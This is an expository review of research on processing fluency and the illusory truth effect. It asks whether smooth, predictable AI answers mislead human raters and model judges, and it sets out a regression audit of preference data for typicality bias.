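# Processing fluency as a false signal of truth for human raters and model judges

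## What fluency is and when it is a sign of truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. A short sentence in dark type on a familiar subject is easier to take in than the same content in pale type and legal prose. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that this ease affects judgements that ought to have little to do with it, including whether a statement is true. The best-known example is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before.

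The effect matters in practice because AI developers depend on ratings. People, and increasingly other language models, compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to measure the model and train it further. Language models write smooth prose whether they are right or wrong, so a rater who takes smoothness for truth will miss errors they would have caught in clumsier prose. How often this happens is disputed. Relying on ease is also not obviously a mistake, because in many settings easy statements are probably true more often than hard ones, which makes ease a reasonable guide for someone with no other evidence.

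### Where ease comes from

Psychologists have studied repetition more than any other source of fluency. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, describe the standard experiment. Participants read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia, and later judge the truth of a second list, half of it repeated from the first and half new. They rate the repeated statements as truer, by a bit under half a standard deviation in a 2010 meta-analysis.

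Some of this rise comes from ordinary memory, when a person recalls hearing the statement somewhere and counts that as confirmation. But the rise also appears when people do not recognise the statement, as Reber and Unkelbach (2010) point out in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. They describe an experiment by Begg and colleagues in which participants learned that one voice spoke only truths and another only falsehoods. Participants still judged the false voice's statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

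People are also more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged statements true more often when the type was blue or red, which stand out well against white, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. This is a clean demonstration of the effect because the colour of the type has no bearing on where a city is.

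Simple wording makes text easier to read. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), 638 people read Guardian news articles, with some paragraphs in their original form and others simplified by language teachers. Simplification cut the time that readers' eyes rested on each word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 milliseconds for second-language readers. The study measured only reading ease and did not ask readers what they believed.

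Familiar phrasing is the source of fluency closest to what language models produce. Readers process a word more easily when the sentence has led them to expect it. Rhyme also helps. People found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than a version ending in "conjointly". The reader need not have seen the exact words before. In experiments that Reber and Unkelbach review, people who had studied letter strings built on a hidden grammar were later quicker to identify new strings from the same grammar. So a sentence that resembles many the reader has seen could feel easy on first reading, though in 2010 Reber and Unkelbach knew of no study showing that this kind of similarity makes people more likely to judge a statement true.

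People feel the total ease of processing a statement but are bad at telling where that ease came from. They notice it most when it is unexpected. Hansen and colleagues found that ease affected judged truth more when very easy statements followed a run of moderately easy ones. A rater who reads polished answers all day may therefore be less swayed by each one, but that is a guess based on trivia statements.

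### When ease is evidence

Suppose that half of the statements reaching a reader are true, that 60% of the true ones are fluent, and that 40% of the false ones are. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 statements, 300 are both true and fluent and 200 are both false and fluent. A fluent statement is then true with probability 300/500, or 0.6, and a hard one with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule does the same sum for any numbers:

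P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ (P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false))

Here P(fluent | true) is the share of true statements that are fluent, and P(true) is the share of all statements that are true.

If a text generator then polishes everything, so that 95% of the true statements and 95% of the false ones are fluent, the counts become 475 and 475. The probability that a fluent statement is true falls to 0.5, which is where the reader started. Fluency stops being informative because it is now equally common in true and false statements. If the generator made 95% of true statements fluent and left the false ones at 40%, a fluent statement would be true with probability of about 0.7, and fluency would be a better guide than before. Fluency is evidence of truth when the ratio of P(fluent | true) to P(fluent | false) is above 1, evidence of nothing when it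 is 1, and evidence against the statement when it is below 1.

Reber and Unkelbach use the same rule to work out when trusting fluency is justified. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, on which a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they take "often enough" to mean more than half the time. They consider only statements that a person has already met, and assume that repetition makes the true and the false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, and P(true | fluent) equals P(true). On their account, trusting fluency is therefore justified as long as more than half of the statements a person meets are true. In their example, 90% of statements are true and people call 60% of fluent statements true, roughly the rate in an experiment with 71 students. People are then right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases.

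The arithmetic is correct but supports less than the word "justified" suggests. Once the fluency terms cancel, fluency does not help a person tell true from false among the statements they have encountered, and someone who called all of them true would be right 90% of the time. A reviewer of the paper gave an example in which fluency makes a statement much more likely to be true, but a fluent statement is still probably false. In the example, one in a thousand of all possible statements is true. A third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. The probability that a fluent statement is true is then about one in four.

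Anyone auditing ratings needs the ratio. A model that is right 80% of the time, and whose right and wrong answers are equally smooth, easily meets Reber and Unkelbach's standard, because a smooth answer from it is true with probability 0.8. But an awkward answer from it is just as likely to be true, so a rater who chose between two of its answers by smoothness would do no better than chance.

There are three reasons to think the ratio is above 1 in ordinary life. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often than any particular false one, and it should become more familiar. True statements also fit together, and Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people processed coherent sets of words more easily than incoherent ones. Finally, speakers mostly say what they believe, which raises P(true). Reber and Unkelbach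 acknowledge that they had almost no direct data on how often people encounter true and false statements. One of the few figures they cite is an error rate below 2% in cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professional database. They also name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions, because people there repeat falsehoods on purpose.

These reasons don't apply well to machine-written text. The pyramid argument depends on repetition, since false heights are unfamiliar because each one is rare. A language model can state a false height once in a sentence whose other words are all familiar, and most of the sentence will still be easy to read. Some connection between fluency and truth may remain, because models learn from text in which the true height is common. The strength of that connection needs to be measured for each model and kind of question.

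### Learning to read ease the other way

If people trust ease because they have learned from experience that it goes with truth, then different experience should change how they interpret it. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this in three experiments. The first varied fluency directly and found the usual effect, that people are more likely to judge fluent statements true.

The second experiment added a training phase with obviously true or false statements, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. For some participants, the true statements appeared in high contrast and the false ones in low contrast. Unkelbach reversed the contrasts for the others. Participants then judged obscure statements, such as whether cactuses can reproduce by parthenogenesis. Those with the ordinary training more often judged the easy-to-read statements true, while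 those with the reversed training more often judged the hard-to-read ones true.

In the third experiment, participants were again trained with contrast but tested with repetition. Those who had learned to associate legibility with falsehood also judged repeated statements false. This transfer is less secure than the reversal for contrast itself, because when contrast and repetition both vary at test, people with the reversed training still treat high contrast as a sign of falsehood but treat repetition as a sign of truth.

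In Unkelbach and Stahl's model, presented in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, repetition raises fluency automatically, but training and beliefs can change how a person interprets that fluency. Skurnik and colleagues found that participants who thought most familiar statements were false used familiarity as a cue to falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also suggests that the interpretation can change, since a simpler theory, that ease feels pleasant and pleasant things seem true, has trouble explaining why repetition would make anything seem more fake.

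So raters can, at least in principle, unlearn the habit of treating ease as a sign of truth. The experiments do not establish how long a new interpretation of ease lasts outside the session in which raters learned it. Reber and Unkelbach compare it to reading a murder mystery, where practised readers know that the easy solution is wrong but do not apply that lesson to the rest of life.

### What cheap polish does to the signal

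Good prose used to require education and editing time, so readers could take it as rough evidence that the writer was competent. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have removed this requirement, so polish is no longer evidence of competence, but readers still trust it as they did before.

The best evidence that a writing signal can lose its value this way comes from hiring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online labour platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information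 about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The mechanism is the same levelling as in the Bayes example, although these studies concern cover letters and workers' ability rather than answers and their truth.

Zhang and colleagues had 81 participants rate fluent fabrications and true summaries. Without a label or other signal to help them, the participants gave the fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). This is weaker support than it looks, because failing to detect a difference does not establish that there is none. The experimenters also chose fabrications that were fluent, so the study can't show how often a model's false statements are as fluent as its true ones, which is the most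 important question here.

### Predictability, the machine's nearest equivalent

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens so far. The surprise score of a text is the average negative log-probability of its tokens; a low score means the text was predictable to the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the surprise score.

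If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average is 1.39, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. This means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens.

Because the score is an average, a single false detail hardly moves it. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to the right year in a 200-token answer and 0.05 to a wrong one, swapping in the wrong year raises the surprise score by about 0.012 and perplexity by a little over 1%. A change of tone affects far more tokens and can easily shift the score by more.

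Researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, and some evidence supports this. Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared many ways of predicting how much easier a simplified text would be to read, from old readability formulas to asking GPT-5 for a school grade. Surprisal, the negative log-probability of each word, tended to predict best, though it was computed with a model of only 70 million parameters.

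Perplexity is only an analogue of felt ease. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions that surprisal is just a probability given a context. A model has a perplexity for a text whether or not it has anything like an experience of reading. Perplexity also leaves out half the sources of human fluency. It stays the same if the text is printed in pale yellow or if a rater saw the same claim yesterday.

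Model and human predictions agree only moderately when compared directly. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small language models predicted people's completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences. The best correlation was 0.45, and the match was poorest for the less common completions. Two of the models correlated with each other at 0.92, so they resembled each other much more than either resembled people. Using a larger model may not help, since the paper cites earlier work in which larger models fitted human reading worse. A surprise score depends on the model used to compute it, so a study that uses one should name the model.

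Very low perplexity can be a sign of bad text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives perplexities for a handful of generated continuations. One of the lowest was for a continuation made up of repetitions, and the highest was for a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. A human reader would easily rank the well-formed sentence above the repetitive text.

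### How ratings enter training

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answers that raters tended to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The finished model therefore picks up the raters' habits, both good and bad. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use a model judge, which is a language model instructed to score or compare answers.

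Raters can go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse. Typicality bias is a preference, among equally good answers, for text that a base model finds likely. (A base model is trained only to predict text, before any training on ratings.) Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above what their quality warrants. It may look like typicality bias, since a model tends to find its own writing predictable, but a judge could in principle have either without the other. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as right. It is more useful than overall accuracy for detecting a problem with fluent falsehoods, because accuracy can look respectable even when the rater accepts most of the wrong answers.

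### Three claims to test

The worry about fluent AI answers combines three claims. They need different evidence, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

Calling fluency a false signal of truth requires evidence that raters reward it even when truth is held fixed. A test has to compare answers that are equally correct but differ in how easy they are to process, or adjust for correctness using a measure that doesn't depend on the raters' taste. Otherwise, raters may prefer the fluent answers because those answers are also better. For model judges, the same test uses perplexity in place of ease, although the two correspond only loosely.

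Another claim is that fluency in model output is a weak guide to truth, meaning that the ratio in the Bayes example is close to 1. If it were well above 1, a rater who relied on fluency would often choose the right answer anyway, and the first claim would describe a mostly harmless shortcut. The ratio may vary by subject. A model might be noticeably more fluent when it is right about arithmetic than when it is wrong, but equally fluent either way about medieval history.

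The last is that selection or training enlarges the preference. A rater's slight preference for smooth answers may do little harm in a single comparison. It could do more when a developer generates many answers and keeps only the top-scoring one, or trains a model for a long time against a reward model that has learned the same preference. It could also have little effect if real differences in quality influence the scores much more.

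## How much repetition and ease of reading change what people believe

The oldest test of whether people favor statements that are easier to process, when truth is held fixed, is an experiment on repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects. Few students were likely to know which were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the effect of repetition, quotes a true statement, that when a man in Malaysia is jailed for drunkenness, his wife is jailed too, and a false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies.

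The students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false in three sessions, each two weeks apart. The second and third lists mixed old statements with new ones. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but did not change for the others, so a general increase in trust over the month does not explain the rise.

Most later experiments fit into one session, and participants often do a task unrelated to truth at the first reading, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Researchers usually compare the repeated statements with the new ones in the final list (a between-items comparison). Some instead compare a statement's second rating with its first (within items). Either way, they divide the difference by a standard deviation, so that studies with different rating scales can go into one average:

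d = (mean rating after repetition − mean rating without it) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

Some papers report g, which is d with a small correction for sample size.

### The size of the repetition effect

In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of how repetition affects belief and found an effect of d = 0.39 within items and 0.50 between items. Henderson and colleagues set out to update those figures, but 23 of the studies had not reported standard deviations, and Dechêne and colleagues had estimated the missing values from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues thought this too unreliable to repeat, so they catalogued the research instead.

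Of the 129 studies in Henderson and colleagues' catalogue that reported an overall test of the effect, 96% found it, which is suspiciously high. Even if the effect is real, studies would need about a 96% chance of detecting it to succeed that often, and estimates of that chance for psychology as a whole are below 50%. The obvious explanation is that failed studies went unpublished, although the unpublished studies in the catalogue found the effect about as often.

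Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, did attempt a new meta-analysis, with 182 studies, 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. They found that small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than precise ones, as one would expect if small studies mostly came to light when they worked. To correct for this, they fitted a line relating each study's effect to its precision:

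g = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

Here b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study with no sampling error. The corrected estimate is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Ye and colleagues report an uncorrected average of 0.57 in the paper's *Supplementary Information*, so the correction removes about a third of the apparent effect. If ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, repetition would raise them by about 0.37 points.

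This is the best estimate available, but it has some of the earlier problems. Ye and colleagues also had to fill in missing standard deviations, for 136 of the 366 effects, and their estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the method they used. The correction is also less accurate when studies differ a lot, as these do. Based on their estimates of that variation, and assuming that effects follow a bell curve, 95% of true effects would lie between about −0.5 and 1.25. In roughly one case in five, repetition would have no effect or make statements seem less true. Subtracting 0.37 from a set of ratings therefore can't be relied on to remove the bias.

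Some of the variation has known causes. The table gives Ye and colleagues' corrected estimates for different kinds of experiment. The estimates are not adjusted for one another, so some of the differences between them may have other causes.

| Kind of experiment | Effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged truth at first reading | 0.10 | 78 |
| Participants did an unrelated task at first reading | 0.42 | 213 |
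| Participants only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| No sign of truth or falsity at first reading | 0.43 | 287 |
| Some sign that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Repetition in the same words | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repetition in different words | 0.63 | 16 |

The top row is the most relevant to people who rate AI answers, because they are supposed to judge from the first reading. When participants in experiments did this, the effect nearly vanished. Having to judge may make them recall what they know, or they may later remember their first answer and stick to it. This protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference.

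Repetition raised ratings of true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33) by amounts that did not differ reliably, so it did not help people tell the two apart in these experiments.

Choosing more intelligent raters probably won't prevent the illusory truth effect. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, by De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,196 participants in total. All seven found the effect, with no evidence that it depended on intelligence, a preference for firm answers or whether people thought intuitively or analytically. However, the effect varies substantially from person to person in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026), which combines 808,231 judgements from 12,249 participants. In a separate analysis of eight data sets, five contained people who reliably rated repeated statements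 as less true. The average effect may therefore hide some raters who need no correction and a few who need the opposite one.

### Ease without repetition

The estimate of 0.37 is for repetition alone, but a polished answer that a rater reads for the first time is easy to read without having been repeated. Experiments that vary print or phrasing are closer to this case, though there are fewer of them and their results are less consistent.

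Print contrast has the better support. Reber and Schwarz reported the effect with coloured type in 1999, and Unkelbach's first experiment found it again in 2007, so its direction is fairly secure. Its size is uncertain, but it seems to be smaller than the repetition effect, as reviewers of the meta-analysis point out in the published *Peer Review File*. They add that this doesn't mean perceptual ease is a weaker influence than ease of meaning. Darker type may add less ease than a second reading does, and a fair comparison would need contrast and repetition to make statements feel equally easy.

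The evidence for the rhyme effect is weaker. It comes from McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), the only paper De keersmaecker and colleagues cite for it. The experiment used sayings about how people behave, which can't be checked the way a city's location can, so it is better evidence that rhyme makes a saying seem wise than that rhyme makes a factual claim seem true. This weakness matters little for judging AI answers, which seldom rhyme.

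Sentence structure is more relevant because much of what a language model does to a clumsy draft is clean up its syntax. In two experiments, making the syntax more or less complicated did not change how true people judged statements to be, although the same research reproduced the repetition effect. This counts against the fluency account, though its defenders can reply that participants noticed the awkward syntax and allowed for it. That may be right, but if the theory can explain either result, it doesn't predict much.

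Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judge a statement truer when its language is concrete. Henderson ran a replication with the method and analysis fixed in advance, and in a doctoral thesis expressed doubt about that effect and scepticism about other subtle effects.

Many studies have found that repetition moderately increases belief. Good sentence construction is closer to what raters encounter in AI answers, but fewer studies have tested it, and some found no effect. Polish may still increase trust in AI answers, but that needs to be tested directly.

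### Whether knowing the answer helps

AI developers sometimes pay experts to rate answers in their own fields, assuming that their knowledge will protect them from being misled. Psychologists similarly used to assume that repetition affects belief only when people don't know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements about facts that most people know and checking afterwards what each participant knew. Repetition still made false statements seem truer to people who knew the correct answer.

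To find out why, they compared two models of how a person reaches an answer, both of which use three probabilities. K is the chance that the person recalls the relevant fact, F is the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and G is the chance that they guess "true" when they have neither the fact nor ease to rely on.

In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory, and if the fact turns up they answer correctly. Ease has an influence only if the search fails. The chance of accepting a false statement is

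P("true") = (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

In the fluency-first model, ease can settle the matter before knowledge comes into play. The person consults memory only if it does not. The chance of accepting a false statement is then

P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

For true statements, both models give the probability of a "true" answer as 1 − (1 − K) × (1 − F) × (1 − G), so with the same three values their predictions can differ only for false statements. According to Heck and Schmidt (2024), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, repetition makes people readier to answer "true" when they lack knowledge if knowledge comes first, but reduces their ability to tell true from false if fluency comes first.

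The models make very different predictions for an expert. In this invented example, an expert recalls the relevant fact 90% of the time and a novice 10% of the time. Both guess "true" half the time, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows how often each would accept a false statement.

| Rater and model | New statement | Repeated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% |
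| Expert, fluency first | 14.5% | 24% |
| Novice, knowledge first | 49.5% | 54% |
| Novice, fluency first | 50.5% | 56% |

The two models predict nearly the same effect of repetition for the novice. For the expert, repetition raises acceptance of false statements by 0.5 percentage points in the knowledge-first model and 9.5 points in the fluency-first model. In the fluency-first model, the increase is larger for the expert than for the novice, because the novice already accepted half of the false statements before repetition.

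Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute that conclusion because the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine and assumed that people recall the relevant fact equally often for true and false statements. They think recall is harder for false statements. A reader who knows what "nocturnal" means may still miss the error in a sentence saying that nocturnal desert animals sleep at night, because most of the sentence matches what they know and they have to notice the one part that doesn't.

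Shechter and Klauer revised the model to allow for this and refitted seven existing data sets. The two models fit these data about equally well, so Shechter and Klauer ran two experiments that might distinguish between them.

The first study had 198 participants and added absurd falsehoods to the usual true statements and plausible falsehoods. If fluency comes first, repetition should increase belief in absurd statements about as much as in the others. Instead, the effect was smaller for absurd statements (d = 0.17) than for plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even with extra freedom in how repetition affected fluency.

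In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. For example, a student might learn that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before judging whether a glider or a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. Other hints were irrelevant. Useful hints made the students much more accurate but did not change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but still fitted badly by the usual statistical test. Both models also predicted that repetition would have a larger effect on false statements, but it had a larger effect on true ones.

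The first experiment is good evidence against the strong claim that ease overrides knowledge. The second is much weaker evidence, because both models failed and one only did better than the other. The comparison was also somewhat uneven in both experiments, since only the knowledge-first model had an extra parameter to allow for people recalling less when a statement is false. Repetition slightly raised belief even in the absurd statements, so strong knowledge reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Aktepe and Heck note in *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth* that other studies of very implausible statements conflict.

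The dispute may matter less for expert raters than it seems. K is the chance that a rater recalls the right fact while judging, which is lower than the chance that they know it. Errors in AI answers are also seldom absurd. In either model, a cardiologist who reads a wrong dosage in a smoothly written paragraph and does not stop to recall the right one is relying on ease of reading.

The way a rating task presents answers might affect K, the chance that a rater recalls the relevant fact. Shechter and Klauer note that the knowledge check used by Fazio and colleagues showed the true and false versions of a statement together, which makes the right fact easier to recall than when the false version appears alone. Two AI answers that disagree about a date could help a rater in the same way, but two answers with the same wrong date would not.

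### Explanations other than ease

Repetition also changes memory, and some of its effect on belief may not come from how easy a statement feels. In the model by Unkelbach and Stahl, recollection is a source of belief separate from fluency. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010) propose that retrieving a statement from memory could make it seem more valid, even if nobody has repeated it. Neither explanation would give a new, well-written AI answer any advantage.

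The main newer alternative is the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom. De keersmaecker and colleagues illustrate it with the statement that Van Gogh painted *Starry Night* in Saint-Rémy. To understand it, a reader must connect the painter, the painting and the town in memory. Repetition strengthens these connections, and the reader judges the statement's truth by how many relevant references they have and how well these fit together. The theory can explain why absurd claims gain little from repetition, since their parts do not fit together. It can also explain why repetition still increases belief when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found no sign that rewording weakens the effect, though they had only 16 estimates.

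This theory mostly adds to the fluency account, because a well-connected statement is also easier to process. The two differ more in what they imply for AI answers. If belief depends mainly on connections between ideas, a false claim becomes more believable by linking things the reader already associates with each other, and smooth wording contributes little. If ease of processing is enough, smooth wording should make almost any claim that the reader can't check more believable.

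Response times can help separate some of these influences. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence. The total starts between a "true" boundary and a "false" boundary, and the person answers when it reaches either one. The drift rate is how fast the total tends to move towards a boundary. The starting point shows whether the person leans one way before weighing any evidence, and the non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the statement and pressing a key.

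In the first experiment, with 75 participants, repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster (a higher drift rate), shortened non-decision time, and made people lean towards "true" from the start. These effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes. In the second experiment, 81 participants read questions, some of which they had seen before, and then judged one-word answers, which let the researchers time the reading separately. People read the repeated questions faster. When the researchers modelled only the response to the answer, repetition no longer affected the drift rate, but people still leaned towards "true" from the start.

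A lean of this kind has most influence when a person has little evidence. If the boundaries are a distance *a* apart, the total starts at a distance *z* above the "false" boundary, the drift rate is *v* and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vz)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

When there is no drift, the chance of answering "true" is z ÷ a, the starting point divided by the distance between the boundaries. If the boundaries are 2 units apart, moving the starting point from the middle to 1.2 raises this chance from 50% to 60%. With a strong drift towards "false" (v = −2), the same move raises it only from about 2% to 4%. If expertise produces stronger drift towards the right answer, an expert would be mostly, but not completely, protected from the lean towards "true". That is closer to the knowledge-first prediction, and it does not require either process to come first.

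Repetition sped up reading in the experiments, which supports ease of reading as part of the explanation. But the experiments do not show that faster reading made people lean towards "true". People could also have leaned that way because they recognised the question. An earlier paper by Stump reports that people tend to be more confident after judging repeated statements, so confidence ratings may not reveal where repetition has misled raters.

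### From trivia to long answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from short statements that experimenters chose because participants were unlikely to know whether they were true. Of the 181 studies that Henderson and colleagues catalogued, 75% used trivia and 82% repeated the statements word for word. Most held the first reading and the test in the same session. Only 8% tested whether participants already knew the answers, and more than half used students. Every published study came from one of 12 Western countries. Ye and colleagues, searching five years later, included one article from Asia and one from South America. Companies that employ raters in Kenya or the Philippines therefore have very little evidence about people in those countries.

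The short delays probably make repetition look more powerful than it would be over months. Henderson's thesis also reports that the effect shrinks with time, although the pattern across studies in the meta-analysis is less consistent. But delays are also short when raters work. A rater may read several answers to the same question within a few minutes, and if they all come from one model, they may contain the same mistake, which would be familiar by the fourth answer. It is hard to predict whether the mistake would also seem truer, because the rater has been judging truth from the start, and doing so nearly removed the effect in the trivia experiments.

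The trivia results are harder to apply to long AI answers. Each trivia statement makes one claim and gets one judgement, but a long answer may make thirty claims, one of them wrong, and the rater gives the whole answer a single score that also reflects tone, completeness and layout. Good prose could make all thirty claims easier to accept, or it could make the wrong one easier to spot. Neither the trivia experiments nor the studies of print colour can distinguish these possibilities.

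Raters can also look things up. De keersmaecker and colleagues excluded 22 participants from their study of political headlines for searching online. That was reasonable for measuring belief without outside help, but a person checking an AI answer should look things up.

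## Testing whether human ratings reward familiar text

The trivia experiments don't show whether familiarity also affects how people rate long AI answers. Developers have large collections of these ratings, and an auditor can test them for a preference for familiar text. The auditor takes pairs of equally correct answers and checks whether raters tend to prefer the one that is more predictable under a base model.

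### The audit

The auditor needs at least two answers to each prompt, a correctness score for every answer, a record of which answer raters preferred, and a base model whose token probabilities are available. The audit has four steps.

1. Pair up answers to the same prompt that have the same correctness score.
2. Give the base model the prompt followed by each answer, and average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This average, ℓ, is the surprise score with its sign reversed, so a higher ℓ means a more predictable answer.
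3. Record each answer's length and formatting, such as the number of headings, bullet points and bold phrases.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the differences between the two answers.

For answers A and B, the regression is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D))

D = α × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) + λ × (length_A − length_B) + φ × (format_A − format_B)

The auditor wants to know α. The other two coefficients account for raters who like long or heavily formatted answers. If α is 0, predictability doesn't affect the choice between answers of the same length and format. If α is positive and A's surprise score is 1 lower than B's, the odds that raters prefer A are e^α times what they would be if the scores were equal.

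A base model suits this purpose better than a chat model, because training on ratings may already have given a chat model the preference the auditor is looking for. The scores depend on the model, so the regression is worth repeating with a second base model. Several pairs can share a prompt, so the standard errors should be clustered by prompt.

### The HelpSteer result

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ran a simpler version of this audit, without the controls for length and format. They wanted to explain why chat models give such similar answers when asked repeatedly for, say, a joke about coffee. The paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, provides the main evidence that human preference data contain a typicality bias.

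They start from a model of how much a rater values an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and ε is noise. The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. Choices still vary, because the standard Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in value into a probability:

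P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers are also equally useful, r_true cancels too, and only α and the difference in log-probability remain. The audit therefore uses pairs with equal correctness. This makes the correctness score a proxy for everything that makes an answer useful, which is a strong assumption.

HelpSteer is a public dataset in which people scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, and fitted a model that used the answers' predictability to estimate which one had the higher helpfulness score. They also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, controlling for the difference in correctness.

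| Pairs | Base model | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| All, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| All, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain estimates this far from zero. In the pairs with equal correctness, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival would win about 59% of the time. The paper's reported gain of 17 to 19 percentage points compares an answer one standard deviation above its rival with one that is one standard deviation below. The table implies that a standard deviation is about 0.6 on the surprise score, so the 59% applies when the less predictable answer has nearly twice the perplexity of the other. The odds ratios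 are higher in the full set, even though α is lower, because those pairs differ more in predictability.

An effect of this size only slightly favours a common falsehood over an unfamiliar truth when the rest of the text is the same. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, replacing the right year with an unlikely wrong one changed the surprise score by 0.012. With α at 0.57, that raises the predicted probability of choosing the more familiar version from 50% to 50.2%.

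Auditors with small datasets may get imprecise estimates of α, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. With 500 pairs like those in HelpSteer, the standard error would be about 0.27, so an α of 0.57 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

The equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added token, while the regression uses the average per token. A long answer can therefore be improbable as a whole even if its tokens are very predictable on average. The average is the more sensible measure of familiar wording, but the regression's estimates of α cannot be used directly in the equation.

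The appendix of *Verbalized Sampling* covers four more datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five base models. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness scores, so the paper only measures how often the preferred answer was the more predictable one. The rates run from 51.6% to 61.7%. The paper describes them as 4 to 12 points above chance, but two are less than 4 points above, and the lowest is within the margin of error of 50%. The rates are lowest, 51.6% to 56.4%, for human comparisons of summaries.

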